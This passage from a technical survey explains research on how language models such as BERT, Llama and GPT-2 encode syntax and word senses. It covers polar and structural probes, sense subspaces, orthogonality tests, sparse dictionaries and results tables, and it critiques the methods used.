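Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, looked for relation directions in the word vectors themselves. Like the structural probe, their polar probe is a single matrix *B*, but it uses the direction of the transformed difference *B*(*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub>) as well as its length. The length shows whether two words are linked, and the direction shows which relation links them.

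To train it, they added a second term to the structural probe's loss. This term compares pairs of true edges, *s* and *s*′, taken from any sentences:

(cos(*Bs*, *Bs*′) − *t*)², where *t* = 1 if the edges have the same relation and *t* = 0 otherwise.

Training pushes edges of the same relation to line up and edges of different relations to be perpendicular. Each relation's prototype vector is the sum of its transformed training edges. The probe labels a new edge with the relation whose prototype comes closest to lying along the same line as the edge. Whether the edge points along the prototype or against it shows which word is the head, so no separate depth probe is needed.

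Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank, a corpus of blogs, emails, reviews and other web texts. They applied it to BERT-large and to two decoder-only models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. To measure how consistent the directions were, they calculated how often two edges with the same relation had a higher cosine similarity than two edges with different relations, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

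| Vectors compared | Score |
|---|---|
| After the polar probe | 95% |
| Without a probe | 80% |
| After the structural probe | 74% |
| After a polar probe on an untrained network | 50% |

The 80% without any probe is surprisingly high. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute it to parts of speech, because nouns cluster in one region and verbs in another, so most steps from a noun to a verb point roughly the same way. Some of the polar probe's output may therefore reflect parts of speech. But parts of speech cannot separate subjects from objects, since both are usually nouns attached to a verb, and these two relations point in clearly different directions in the researchers' plot of the polar probe's output.

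A stricter measure counts an edge only if the probe finds the right link, head and relation. At layer 16, the best layer in all three models, the polar probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama 2 and 60.6% on Mistral. Its score on Llama 2 was nearly double the structural probe's. The polar probe's UUAS was about the same as the structural probe's, so using directions did not make it worse at recovering the tree. It worked best with 128 dimensions.

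These averages do not separate out sentences in which one word has several dependents with the same relation, where the two parts of the loss conflict. For "small" and "grey", the new term is minimized by a cosine of 1, which would merge the two words, while the structural term is minimized by a squared distance of 2 between them.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested both probes on 80,000 constructed sentences. Both became less accurate as the distance between subject and verb grew, but the polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly. Even with a consistent direction for subjects, a single prepositional phrase could cause the polar probe to make errors. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". This happened more often when both nouns agreed with the verb in number,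 and less often with BERT-large than with the decoder-only models.

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) met the two-adjectives problem again in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, when they moved from grammar to relations described in a text, such as family ties and stops on a metro line. Three sisters are each siblings of the other two, and no single vector can lead from each sister to both of the others, so the researchers gave "sibling of" no direction. Fixed directions also can't distinguish someone's mother's father from their father's mother, because adding the same vectors in a different order leads to the same point.

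A fixed direction is exactly right for variables ordered by size. With "greater than" as the only relation, the variables form a chain, which fits on a straight line, and the scores for relation type peaked with two dimensions. Across all the kinds of structure tested, the predicted distances in the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true distances, and the scores for relation type reached 0.5 to 0.7. Both scores fell as the structures grew. For metro maps and for descriptions of who helps or follows whom, adding two entities cut the relation-type score by more than half.

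## Separate subspaces for syntax and meaning

The position of a word's vector in BERT reflects both the word's place in the syntax tree and its meaning. Occurrences of "die", for example, cluster by sense. To resolve this apparent contradiction, Coenen and colleagues conjectured that BERT's space divides into several linear subspaces, some for syntactic and some for semantic information. Two words could then be close together in one subspace and far apart in another.

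For this to be true, information about word senses must lie in a limited part of the space, and that part must overlap little with the one that holds the syntax tree. Coenen and colleagues offered one piece of evidence for each claim.

### The sense probe and its random control

To find a subspace for senses, Coenen and colleagues trained a matrix like the structural probe's on the final-layer vectors of BERT-base. The training data came from SemCor, a corpus annotated with word senses. They kept only words with at least two senses that each occurred at least twice, which left 8,542 of the 33,362 senses. The loss rewarded high cosine similarity between occurrences with the same sense and low similarity between occurrences with different senses. At first, training only pushed well-separated clusters further apart, so they stopped rewarding a change in similarity once it exceeded 0.1.

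Coenen and colleagues tested the probe by averaging the transformed training vectors of each sense and assigning every test word to the sense with the nearest average. If a word was not in the training data, the classifier chose its most common sense. Always choosing the most common sense scores 64.8, and using BERT's untransformed vectors scores 71.1. As a control, they replaced the trained matrix with a random one of the same shape.

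| Dimensions kept | Trained probe | Random probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

The trained probe does as well with 128 dimensions as BERT does with 768, which Coenen and colleagues took as support for the idea that word senses occupy a lower-dimensional space. But a random matrix with 128 rows scores only 1.65 points lower. Its gain over always choosing the most common sense is about three quarters of the trained probe's, or about three fifths with 64 rows.

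Random matrices work so well because they roughly preserve all distances. With suitably scaled random entries, a matrix with *k* rows distorts squared distances by the same proportion as random branches in *k* dimensions do, typically 12.5% for 128 rows and 18% for 64. The error does not depend on the vectors' original number of dimensions. A classifier that picks the sense with the nearest average can tolerate errors of this size, because it fails only when two senses are almost equally near. Almost any 128 dimensions would therefore work, whether or not BERT reserves a subspace for senses.

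The remaining evidence for a special subspace is the difference between the columns, which grows as the number of dimensions shrinks. This difference shows that some directions carry more information about word senses than others, which is expected unless BERT spread this information perfectly evenly. Coenen and colleagues give one score per size, so the table does not show how much the results vary between random matrices.

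If the rest of the space held mostly syntax, discarding it should also make senses easier to tell apart. In the final layer, discarding it improved the score by at most 0.4 points over the untransformed vectors. The gains were larger in earlier layers, which fits the conjecture better. A more direct test, which Coenen and colleagues did not report, would be to delete the sense subspace and check whether the score falls to 64.8.

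### How perpendicular are two random subspaces?

For the second claim, Coenen and colleagues multiplied the matrix of their sense probe, *A*, by that of Hewitt and Manning's syntax probe, *B*. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes. The singular values of *A*<sup>T</sup>*B* and *AB*<sup>T</sup> fell to zero faster than those of *A* or *B* alone. They concluded from this that the two probes use orthogonal (perpendicular) directions.

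If each row of a probe's matrix is a direction that the probe uses, the entries of *AB*<sup>T</sup> are the inner products between the two probes' directions. They are all zero if the subspaces are perpendicular. *A*<sup>T</sup>*B* doesn't show whether the subspaces are perpendicular, because rotating the output of *B* changes *A*<sup>T</sup>*B* but none of the probe's distances.

The singular values of *AB*<sup>T</sup> can fall quickly even when the two subspaces are identical, so a fast fall does not show that they are perpendicular. If *A* and *B* were the same matrix, with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the singular values of *AB*<sup>T</sup> would be the squares of these, 1, 0.25 and 0.01.

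Comparing the subspaces properly requires first removing the stretching, by replacing each matrix with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. The singular values of the product are then the cosines of the principal angles. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, defines these angles by pairing the directions of one subspace with those of the other, so that each direction is perpendicular to all but its partner. Identical subspaces have cosines that are all 1, and perpendicular subspaces have cosines that are all 0.

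These cosines need a baseline, because even random subspaces of a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so if the vector points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, each squared coordinate is 1/768 on average. A given 64-dimensional subspace therefore contains, on average, 64/768 of the vector's squared length, or about 0.083. This is also the mean squared cosine between two random 64-dimensional subspaces.

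Aubrun derives the whole distribution of the angles for large spaces. When both subspaces take up a share α of the dimensions, the largest squared cosine is 4α(1 − α), which is 0.31 here, so the closest pair of directions is about 56° apart. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) identifies the exact distribution for spaces of any size, so one could calculate how surprising an observed set of angles is.

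The angles between the sense and syntax probes would support the conjecture only if they were closer to 90° than the angles between random subspaces. Coenen and colleagues compared the products only with *A* and *B* themselves, so their evidence doesn't show whether the conjecture is true. Even random subspaces may be too lenient a baseline, because BERT's vectors vary more along some directions than others, and two probes that both weight those directions heavily would overlap more than random subspaces do.

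### One rotation for several structures

A better test is to train probes for syntax and meaning together, in the same coordinates. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, start from the fact that any matrix *B* is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), followed by a stretch along each axis and then another rotation. The last rotation has no effect on distances, so they drop it. Their probe predicts the distance

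‖*d* ⊙ *V*<sup>T</sup>(*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub>)‖²,

where *V*<sup>T</sup> is the first rotation, *d* is a list of scaling factors, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. For a single task, this is mathematically equivalent to the structural probe. For several tasks, they train one shared rotation and a separate list of factors for each task. In training, most factors shrink to practically zero, so one can count the dimensions that each task uses and see which ones they share.

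They trained the probe on BERT-large to predict distances and depths in four structures:

- the syntax tree;
- the hypernymy tree of WordNet, a lexical database that places "dog" below "animal";
- the order of the words in the sentence;
- randomly generated trees, as a control.

The table shows the distance tasks at layer 16. The last column gives the overlap expected if each task's dimensions were chosen at random from the 1,024 available.

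| Pair of structures | Dimensions used | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and hypernymy | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 |
| Syntax and word order | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 |
| Hypernymy and word order | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9 |
| Syntax and random trees | 126 and 262 | 30 | 32 |
| Hypernymy and random trees | 131 and 262 | 19 | 34 |
| Word order and random trees | 70 and 262 | 50 | 18 |

Syntax and hypernymy share no dimensions, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. Limisiewicz and Mareček argue that syntax overlaps with word order because one can often guess a dependency from the positions of the words. That is plausible, but the overlap between random trees and word order is just as far above chance, so the amount of overlap alone is weak evidence for this explanation.

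The shared rotation affects these counts because it forces the directions of two tasks to be either identical or perpendicular. The probe cannot represent two directions at an angle of 60°, for example. If BERT's syntactic and lexical directions met at such angles, this constraint should make the predictions worse. Training all eight tasks together instead of using separate probes lowered the correlation with the true distances only from 0.842 to 0.832 for syntax and from 0.803 to 0.792 for hypernymy. A perpendicular arrangement therefore describes both structures almost as well.

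The separation also depends on the layer. It is complete in layers 6 and 16, weaker in the first layer, and almost absent in the last layer, where Coenen and colleagues had looked for it in the smaller model.

Hypernymy is also a narrow measure of meaning. Limisiewicz and Mareček looked up each word by its dictionary form and part of speech, so their lexical task concerns a word's place in WordNet more than its sense in a particular sentence. They claim that BERT separately encodes the syntactic and lexical structures they tested, not that the two kinds of information are unrelated, and they expect that other annotations might reveal some overlap.

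The scaling factors also show how concentrated each structure is. With a strong penalty on the number of dimensions, a single dimension was enough to predict a word's depth in the syntax tree with a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.858 for 137 dimensions. Under the same penalty, syntactic distance kept 14 dimensions and its correlation fell from 0.842 to 0.746, so depth is much closer to being a feature with its own direction. Lexical distance was more spread out and kept 52 dimensions.

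### How many dimensions does grammar need?

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, measured the size of such subspaces for simpler grammatical properties. They projected the vectors of ELMo and BERT-base onto *d* dimensions and trained the projection jointly with a small neural network, with one hidden layer, that predicted a property from the projected vectors. They repeated this for every *d* from 1 to 32 and for larger powers of two, and recorded the smallest *d* whose accuracy was within five points of the best.

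The properties were a word's part of speech, the type of relation between two linked words, and which word is a given word's head. Each had a control task with arbitrary labels. For part of speech, every word in the vocabulary received a random tag that it kept in all sentences.

| Task | BERT layer 1 | BERT layer 8 | BERT layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 84% in 5 dimensions | 88% in 7 | 85% in 10 |
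| Control | 80% in 128 | 75% in 256 | 68% in 256 |
| Type of relation | 88% in 6 | 90% in 5 | 88% in 6 |
| Control | 43% in 256 | 25% in 64 | 20% in 24 |
| Head of a word | 71% in 17 | 81% in 13 | 76% in 20 |
| Control | 80% in 9 | 71% in 12 | 65% in 11 |

Part of speech takes at most 10 dimensions in every layer tested, while its control, which uses arbitrary tags, takes up to 256. The sense probe had no such contrast with its control. To learn arbitrary tags, a probe must recognise individual words, which evidently requires many dimensions. A sense always belongs to a particular word, so a subspace for word senses is unlikely to be as small as one for parts of speech.

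The control for heads is an exception, because it needs fewer dimensions than the real task. Hernandez and Andreas suggest that the control is too easy, because it has only three different labels and a non-linear probe might memorise the right one for each word. They point out that linear probes did worse on the control, but in BERT the drop was at most five points, and there was none in the last layer, so non-linear memorisation can explain little of the result. Without a working control, we can learn little about BERT from the small number of dimensions for heads.

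The subspaces have few dimensions, but they are combinations of many neurons. When Hernandez and Andreas switched off individual neurons, starting with those that mattered least, they could remove about a third of the 768 without much loss of accuracy for part of speech. For relation types, accuracy began to fall immediately. A better choice of which neurons to remove might have left a smaller set.

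A low-dimensional subspace also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the information in it. In a footnote, Hernandez and Andreas call the encodings "low-dimensional but nonlinear", because linear probes with the same number of dimensions did slightly worse. In their appendix, they conclude more mildly that most of the variables are linear. The results for parts of speech fit the appendix better, since the two kinds of probe are within a point of each other in every layer. But for syntactic heads, the non-linear probe is ahead by 3 to 10 points in BERT. Again, linear features describe a relation between two words less well than a property of one word.

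The sweep shows that simple grammatical categories leave most of BERT's space free for other information, but it does not compare syntax with meaning. Hernandez and Andreas then edited BERT's vectors along some of the subspaces for these categories.

### Syntax and meaning in decoder-only models

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for the two subspaces in three decoder-only models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Each sentence had a paraphrase and a partner with the same grammatical template but different words. They trained a map from sentence vectors to two separate blocks of coordinates. The map places sentences with the same template close together in one block and paraphrases close together in the other.

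They compared three kinds of map: a reordering of the neurons, a rotation, and any invertible linear map within limits on how much it stretches. On new sentences, they checked how often the nearest neighbour in each block was a sentence of the right kind. The scores below show the relative advantage of the appropriate block over the other, first for syntax and then for meaning. A score of 0 means no advantage.

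| Model | Reordered neurons | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

Sorting neurons into two groups barely separates syntax from meaning, which agrees with what Hernandez and Andreas found in BERT. An invertible map can make any two subspaces perpendicular if they share no direction, so only the rotation tests whether the subspaces for syntax and meaning are perpendicular in the model's own coordinates. Rotations work well for syntax and less well for meaning. In two of the models, stretching the space considerably improves the score for meaning, so the subspaces in those models are probably separate but not perpendicular.

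Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often share many words, so the block for meaning may partly record vocabulary. They ran their random-label controls on image models and small recurrent networks, not on the language models.

Translations avoid the problem of shared vocabulary. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 English sentences of at most ten words. They represented a sentence's meaning by averaging the vectors of its translations into six languages, and its syntax by averaging the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. They then removed the component along one of these averages from each sentence vector and tested what remained. The table gives the result for the best layer in each case.

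| Component removed | Part-of-speech sequence identified | Paraphrase among the three nearest sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Syntax | 10% | 90% |
| Meaning of a random sentence | 85% | 83% |
| Syntax of a random sentence | 81% | 85% |

Removing either component harms only the matching task, as expected if syntax and meaning are encoded separately. Acevedo and colleagues also compared which sentences were neighbours before and after the removal. Removing meaning affected syntactic similarity no more than removing a random sentence's meaning did, but removing syntax clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases. They conclude that syntax is largely independent of meaning in these vectors, while meaning is only partly separable from syntax. The first measure conflicts with this last point, because there removing syntax made paraphrases slightly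 easier to find.

The experiment removes one direction from each sentence's vector, and that direction differs for each part-of-speech sequence or meaning. It therefore supports linear encoding but does not show that one fixed subspace holds the syntax of all sentences, which the 2019 conjecture requires. In the middle layers, the two averages together account for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length.

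Meaning itself may occupy several subspaces. When Diego-Simón and colleagues applied their polar probe to family ties, metro maps and other described relations, about 32 dimensions were enough to capture most of what the probe could recover. The subspaces for different kinds of structure were largely disjoint, as expected in a space with thousands of dimensions. The subspace for objects arranged in space overlapped strongly with the one for variables ordered by size, and this one clear exception is more informative than the general separation.

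## Word senses as clusters and as directions

Before they looked for a sense subspace, Coenen and colleagues built an interactive tool for viewing BERT's vectors. A user enters a word, and the tool collects 1,000 sentences containing it from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles. BERT-base computes a contextual embedding of the word in each sentence, and the UMAP algorithm plots these embeddings as points on a plane. The map for "die" had clearly separated clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, the sentences seemed to be ordered by how many people died.

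The clusters suggest categories, while the ordering suggests a quantity that varies along a direction, as in the linear representation hypothesis.

### What a flat map can show

UMAP finds each vector's nearest neighbours in the full space and arranges the points so that neighbours stay close together on the plane. Separate islands on the map therefore suggest that occurrences with different meanings are rarely near neighbours. The sizes of the islands and the distances between them mean little, because the algorithm is not designed to preserve them.

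UMAP can turn a straight line in 768 dimensions into a curve on the map, so the map can't show whether the number of deaths is represented as a direction. One could test this by training a linear probe to predict the number in new sentences, but Coenen and colleagues report no such test. They used a linear projection for their drawings of syntax trees because they found UMAP harder to interpret.

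The map also doesn't show why the points form clusters. Coenen and colleagues added the labels by hand, and sentences that share a meaning often also share a topic and a grammatical construction, so any of these could explain the clusters.

### Classifying senses by the nearest average

Coenen and colleagues tested their sense probe with a nearest-average classifier, which also checks the map quantitatively. With BERT's untransformed vectors, the classifier scored 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense, but the same method had already scored 70.1 with ELMo. Accuracy with BERT rose with each layer.

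A nearest-average classifier can do well even when there are no visible clusters. Suppose the vectors for two equally common senses form round, normally distributed clouds whose centres are two standard deviations apart. Choosing the nearer centre is correct 84% of the time, yet the combined cloud has a single peak and no gap. The score of 71.1 therefore shows that the averages of different senses differ, but not that the senses form separate clusters like those on the map.

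### Joining two sentences with "and"

If a word's context determines where its vector lies, changing the context should move the vector. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went" in "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". They measured the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the average vector for its own sense, then divided it by the similarity to the average vector for the other sense. They counted a ratio below 1 as an error.

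Joining the two sentences with "and" lowered the mean ratio in the final layer from 1.43 to 1.28 and raised the error rate from 2.43% to 8.23%. Projecting the vectors into the trained sense subspace helped only a little, lowering the error rate to 2.27% for separate sentences and 7.31% for joined ones. All these rates are far below the classifier's, partly because only two senses compete and the averages come from the same corpus as the test sentences.

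Coenen and colleagues conclude that words "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors". But when they added a random sentence instead, the ratios did not change. A random sentence usually lacks the ambiguous word, so the errors may depend on the word's second occurrence. Adding a sentence about the topic of the other sense, but without the word, would distinguish between the two explanations. The ratio also does not reflect movement that changes both similarities by the same proportion.

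### Words whose senses blend

Some words are easier to divide into senses than others. "Rock" can mean stone or music, but the senses of "book" are harder to separate: it refers to the content in "I read a book" and the object in "I bought a book". Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, tested whether BERT's vectors reflect this difference. They used 56 words with ten sentences each, and annotators had rated how similar the word's meaning was in each pair of sentences.

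For each word, they clustered the ten vectors and calculated how well separated the clusters were. Annotators tended to agree more on words with better-separated clusters, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Clusters based on the annotators' own ratings gave a correlation of 0.80. The figure for BERT is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the layer with the highest correlation.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki also measured the average cosine similarity between ten occurrences of a word. It was higher for words with one sense than for words with several, and it fell as the number of senses grew. This order held when they balanced the groups for word frequency or part of speech. However, frequency alone predicted whether a word had several senses almost as well as BERT's similarities did. A classifier using only frequency was 77% accurate, compared with 79% for one using the similarities.

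Even when all ten sentences used an ambiguous word in the same sense, the word's vectors were less similar to each other than those of a word with only one sense. Separate clusters for separate senses can't explain this. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that the ambiguous words appeared in more varied contexts in BERT's training data.

### Clusters that follow spelling

Clustering without sense labels can pick up differences unrelated to meaning. In *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021) clustered BERT-base vectors of English words from two historical periods. They compared the clusters with groups based on human judgments of meaning and groups based on the word's exact form, such as singular or plural. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance.

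| Input and layer | Agreement with word form | Agreement with meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences, layer 1 | 0.907 | 0.022 |
| Original sentences, layer 12 | 0.389 | 0.116 |
| Target word in dictionary form, layer 1 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Target word in dictionary form, layer 12 | 0.077 | 0.158 |

Replacing the target word with its dictionary form almost removed the influence of spelling, but the clusters still agreed poorly with meaning. A nearest-average classifier avoids much of this problem because it averages vectors that share a label.

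Word senses are easier to separate when they are coarser and their contexts are clearer. *Perturbation* (2026) covers 20 nouns with two to five broad senses each, in Wikipedia sentences that usually make the sense obvious. Cosine similarity separated the senses, and a method based on how training changes the model often separated them more clearly. For the four senses of "square" in the large version of ModernBERT, a newer encoder, cosine similarity scored 0.87 and the training-based method scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

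### Regions and voids

Real sentences provide only scattered points in BERT's space. In *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth*, Karidi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explored the space around and between these points using artificial input vectors, which they call pseudowords. For "The event is in London", they searched for an input vector that could replace the stored vector for "in" and still give the same contextual embedding. With the pseudoword in place, they masked "London" and had BERT fill the gap. BERT should predict other places if the pseudoword has the sense of place, and months or days if it has the sense of time.

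In 94 short sentences with ambiguous verbs and prepositions, BERT's first suggestion fitted the original sense 77.6% of the time with pseudowords, compared with 39.8% with the ordinary stored vector. The missing word itself was the first suggestion in only 24.5% of cases, so the pseudowords did not simply store that word.

As Karidi and colleagues moved the pseudowords away from their starting points, fewer suggestions fitted the original sense. With "The event is in Canada", small moves led to names of countries, but larger ones led to words like "annual" and "amateur", which make no sense in the sentence. They call the regions that produce such words "sense voids".

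They also moved in a straight line from a pseudoword for one sense to a pseudoword for another. On average, the suggestions changed gradually from the first sense to the second, but some pairs had a sharp boundary, and others had a stretch where the suggestions mixed the two senses or fitted neither. A line is a poor candidate for a scale of meaning if its middle has no intelligible meaning.

A pseudoword also rarely worked in a new sentence. For example, the pseudoword for "for" in "The book is for reading" tended to make BERT predict "reading" even after "The cup is for". Karidi and colleagues therefore averaged the pseudowords from 14 sentences for each sense and tested the average in new sentences. BERT's top prediction was right 11.1% of the time with the average, compared with 31.5% with the ordinary stored vector. Fitting a single vector to all 14 sentences raised accuracy to 57.4%.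 So one vector can carry a sense over to new sentences, even though the average of individual pseudowords fails to. But these experiments changed BERT's input vectors, so they are only indirect evidence about the shape of its contextual embeddings.

### When a cluster gives a direction

A cluster is a region that represents a category, while a direction represents a quantity that can vary and combine with others in the same vector.

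Any two clusters with different centres define a line. If the centres are (1, 1) and (4, 5), the difference between them is (3, 4). Along this line, the centres are at 1.4 and 6.4, so a threshold halfway between them separates the senses. Two centres chosen at random would also define such a line, so to count as evidence for a direction in the stronger sense, the line should have meaningful intermediate values, or the same step should have a similar effect on other words.

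With three senses, even a single line that keeps them equally far apart may not exist. Suppose their centres are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2:

| Sense | Centre | Position on horizontal line | Position on vertical line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1.73) | 1 | 1.73 |

If three senses, A, B and C, are equally distant from one another, projecting them onto the line through A and B puts C halfway between the other two, although C is no more a mixture of them than A is of B and C. Projecting them onto a perpendicular line in the same plane makes A and B indistinguishable. No line can keep the three senses distinct and equally distant, because the distance between the outer two points on a line is the sum of the other two distances. Three equally distant senses need a plane, and *k* equally distant senses need *k* −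 1 dimensions.

Word senses can form clusters even when each sense has its own direction. If a word has three senses, represented by the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each use of the word has exactly one sense, its vectors form three clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Finding clusters therefore neither confirms nor refutes the linear representation hypothesis. Vectors that combine several senses at different strengths would be better evidence for it.

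### Static vectors as sums of senses

Such evidence came from models older than BERT. Systems such as word2vec and GloVe produce static vectors, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector for an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses:

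*v*<sub>tie</sub> ≈ α<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>tie1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>tie2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub>*v*<sub>tie3</sub> + …

Here "tie1" might be the piece of clothing and "tie2" a drawn match. The sense vectors are the ones training would produce if each sense had its own spelling in the training text.

Arora and colleagues derive the sum from a simplified model of text in which the topic changes slowly and a word is more likely to appear when its vector points in a similar direction to the topic's. In this model, a single linear map turns the average vector of the words surrounding "tie" into the vector for "tie". If 80% of the occurrences refer to clothing and 20% to matches, the average context vector is 0.8 times the clothing average plus 0.2 times the match average. A linear map preserves weighted sums, so the vector for "tie" combines the vectors for its two senses with the same weights.

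To test this prediction, they replaced each pair of unrelated words with one artificial word and trained its vector on the altered text. With ten pairs, the trained and predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. The similarity was still above 0.7 when the artificial words replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

The formula alone doesn't identify the senses, because there are infinitely many ways to split a vector into a sum. Arora and colleagues therefore required all words to share a set of about 2,000 directions, called atoms, and allowed each word at most five. This method is sparse coding, which would reduce to a form of clustering if each word could use only one atom.

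The five atoms for "tie" lie near words for clothing, sports leagues, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singing. Arora and colleagues note that the last atom or two are often wrong, as happened here. Different words can share an atom, as "tie" shares its clothing atom with words such as "trousers" and "blouse". English has far more word senses than the method has atoms, so the atoms can't give every sense its own direction.

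The weights in this sum reflect how often a word has each sense in the training text, not how strongly a sense is present in a particular sentence. A static vector must combine all the senses of "tie", whereas a contextual embedding can represent only the relevant one. Whether BERT uses shared sense directions was therefore a separate question.

### Sparse dictionaries for contextual embeddings

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the method to BERT, citing both Coenen and colleagues' clusters and Arora and colleagues' sums. They learned one dictionary of directions for all 12 layers and approximated each contextual embedding as a weighted sum of a few of these directions, with no negative weights.

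One direction responded to the word "left". At the input layer, the examples with the strongest responses used the word in several senses. By layer 4, they all used it in the sense of leaving. Yun and colleagues tested this direction on a corpus with part-of-speech labels. The strength of its response alone distinguished the verb "left" from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

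This tests grammar more than meaning, since "left" is also a verb form in "nothing was left". The comparison is also uneven, because the classifier for "left" covered only one word. Still, a dictionary learned without sense labels contained a direction that separates two uses of the word almost perfectly.

Later researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these directions separate word senses. It uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. The direction most active for the word should be the same in both sentences if the meaning is the same, and different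 otherwise.

The table gives the results for publicly available autoencoders trained on three decoder-only models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Same top feature when meanings match | Same top feature when meanings differ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

For Pythia and Gemma, the top feature contains almost no information about whether the meanings match. But Minegishi and colleagues point out that the top feature may represent something other than the word's meaning. The test would miss a sense identified by the second-strongest feature. The results therefore show that one can't tell a word's sense from the top feature, but the models may still have sense directions.

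Minegishi and colleagues also found that, when a word was used with two different meanings, the top feature differed more often from about the sixth layer of GPT-2 small onwards, which they interpret as gradual disambiguation. This is weak evidence by itself, because an autoencoder with randomly chosen features would score almost 100% on this measure. Accuracy avoids that problem because it also counts pairs with the same meaning. Their autoencoders reached an accuracy of at most about 67%.

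### When the clue comes after the word

In "The bank of the river was muddy", BERT's vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river", but a decoder-only model's can't, because "river" comes later.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the vectors of ambiguous words in GPT-2 small, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Depending on the model, they used 156 to 167 sentence pairs for words with unrelated meanings and 86 to 94 for words with related meanings, such as "mouse" for the animal and the device. In all three models, the two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. The next-word predictions calculated from them differed most in the final layers.

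According to Scott and colleagues, an earlier study by Ma and colleagues (2025) also found that sense separation rises and then falls across the layers of Llama and Qwen models. The study measured separation using angles corrected for the crowding of vectors, and the best layer differed between model families. In BERT, by contrast, the nearest-average classifier was most accurate in the last layer.

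Some of the separation that Scott and colleagues measured may not reflect differences in meaning. They paired the sentence about the muddy bank with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". Only "The" precedes "bank" in the first sentence, and only "I need to go to the" precedes it in the second, so most of the evidence for either sense comes later. Other pairs put the clue first, as in "The grizzly bear caught salmon". The researchers also kept only pairs with sufficiently different next-word predictions, which guaranteed some divergence in the final layer.

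Scott and colleagues tested whether the late-layer vectors still mattered by swapping the ambiguous word's vectors between two sentences and letting the model continue. They report that the late-layer vectors determined the output even though they had become more alike. One of their example pairs can't contribute to this result, because "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to "bank". A decoder-only model computes the same vector for the word in both sentences, so swapping has no effect.

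Similar vectors can lead to different predictions. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if the next step of the network multiplies the second coordinate by 5 and ignores the first, the results are 5 and −5. A word sense can therefore have a direction that the model uses even when the vectors for that sense do not form a cluster far from those for the word's other senses.

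## Which inner product makes distances meaningful

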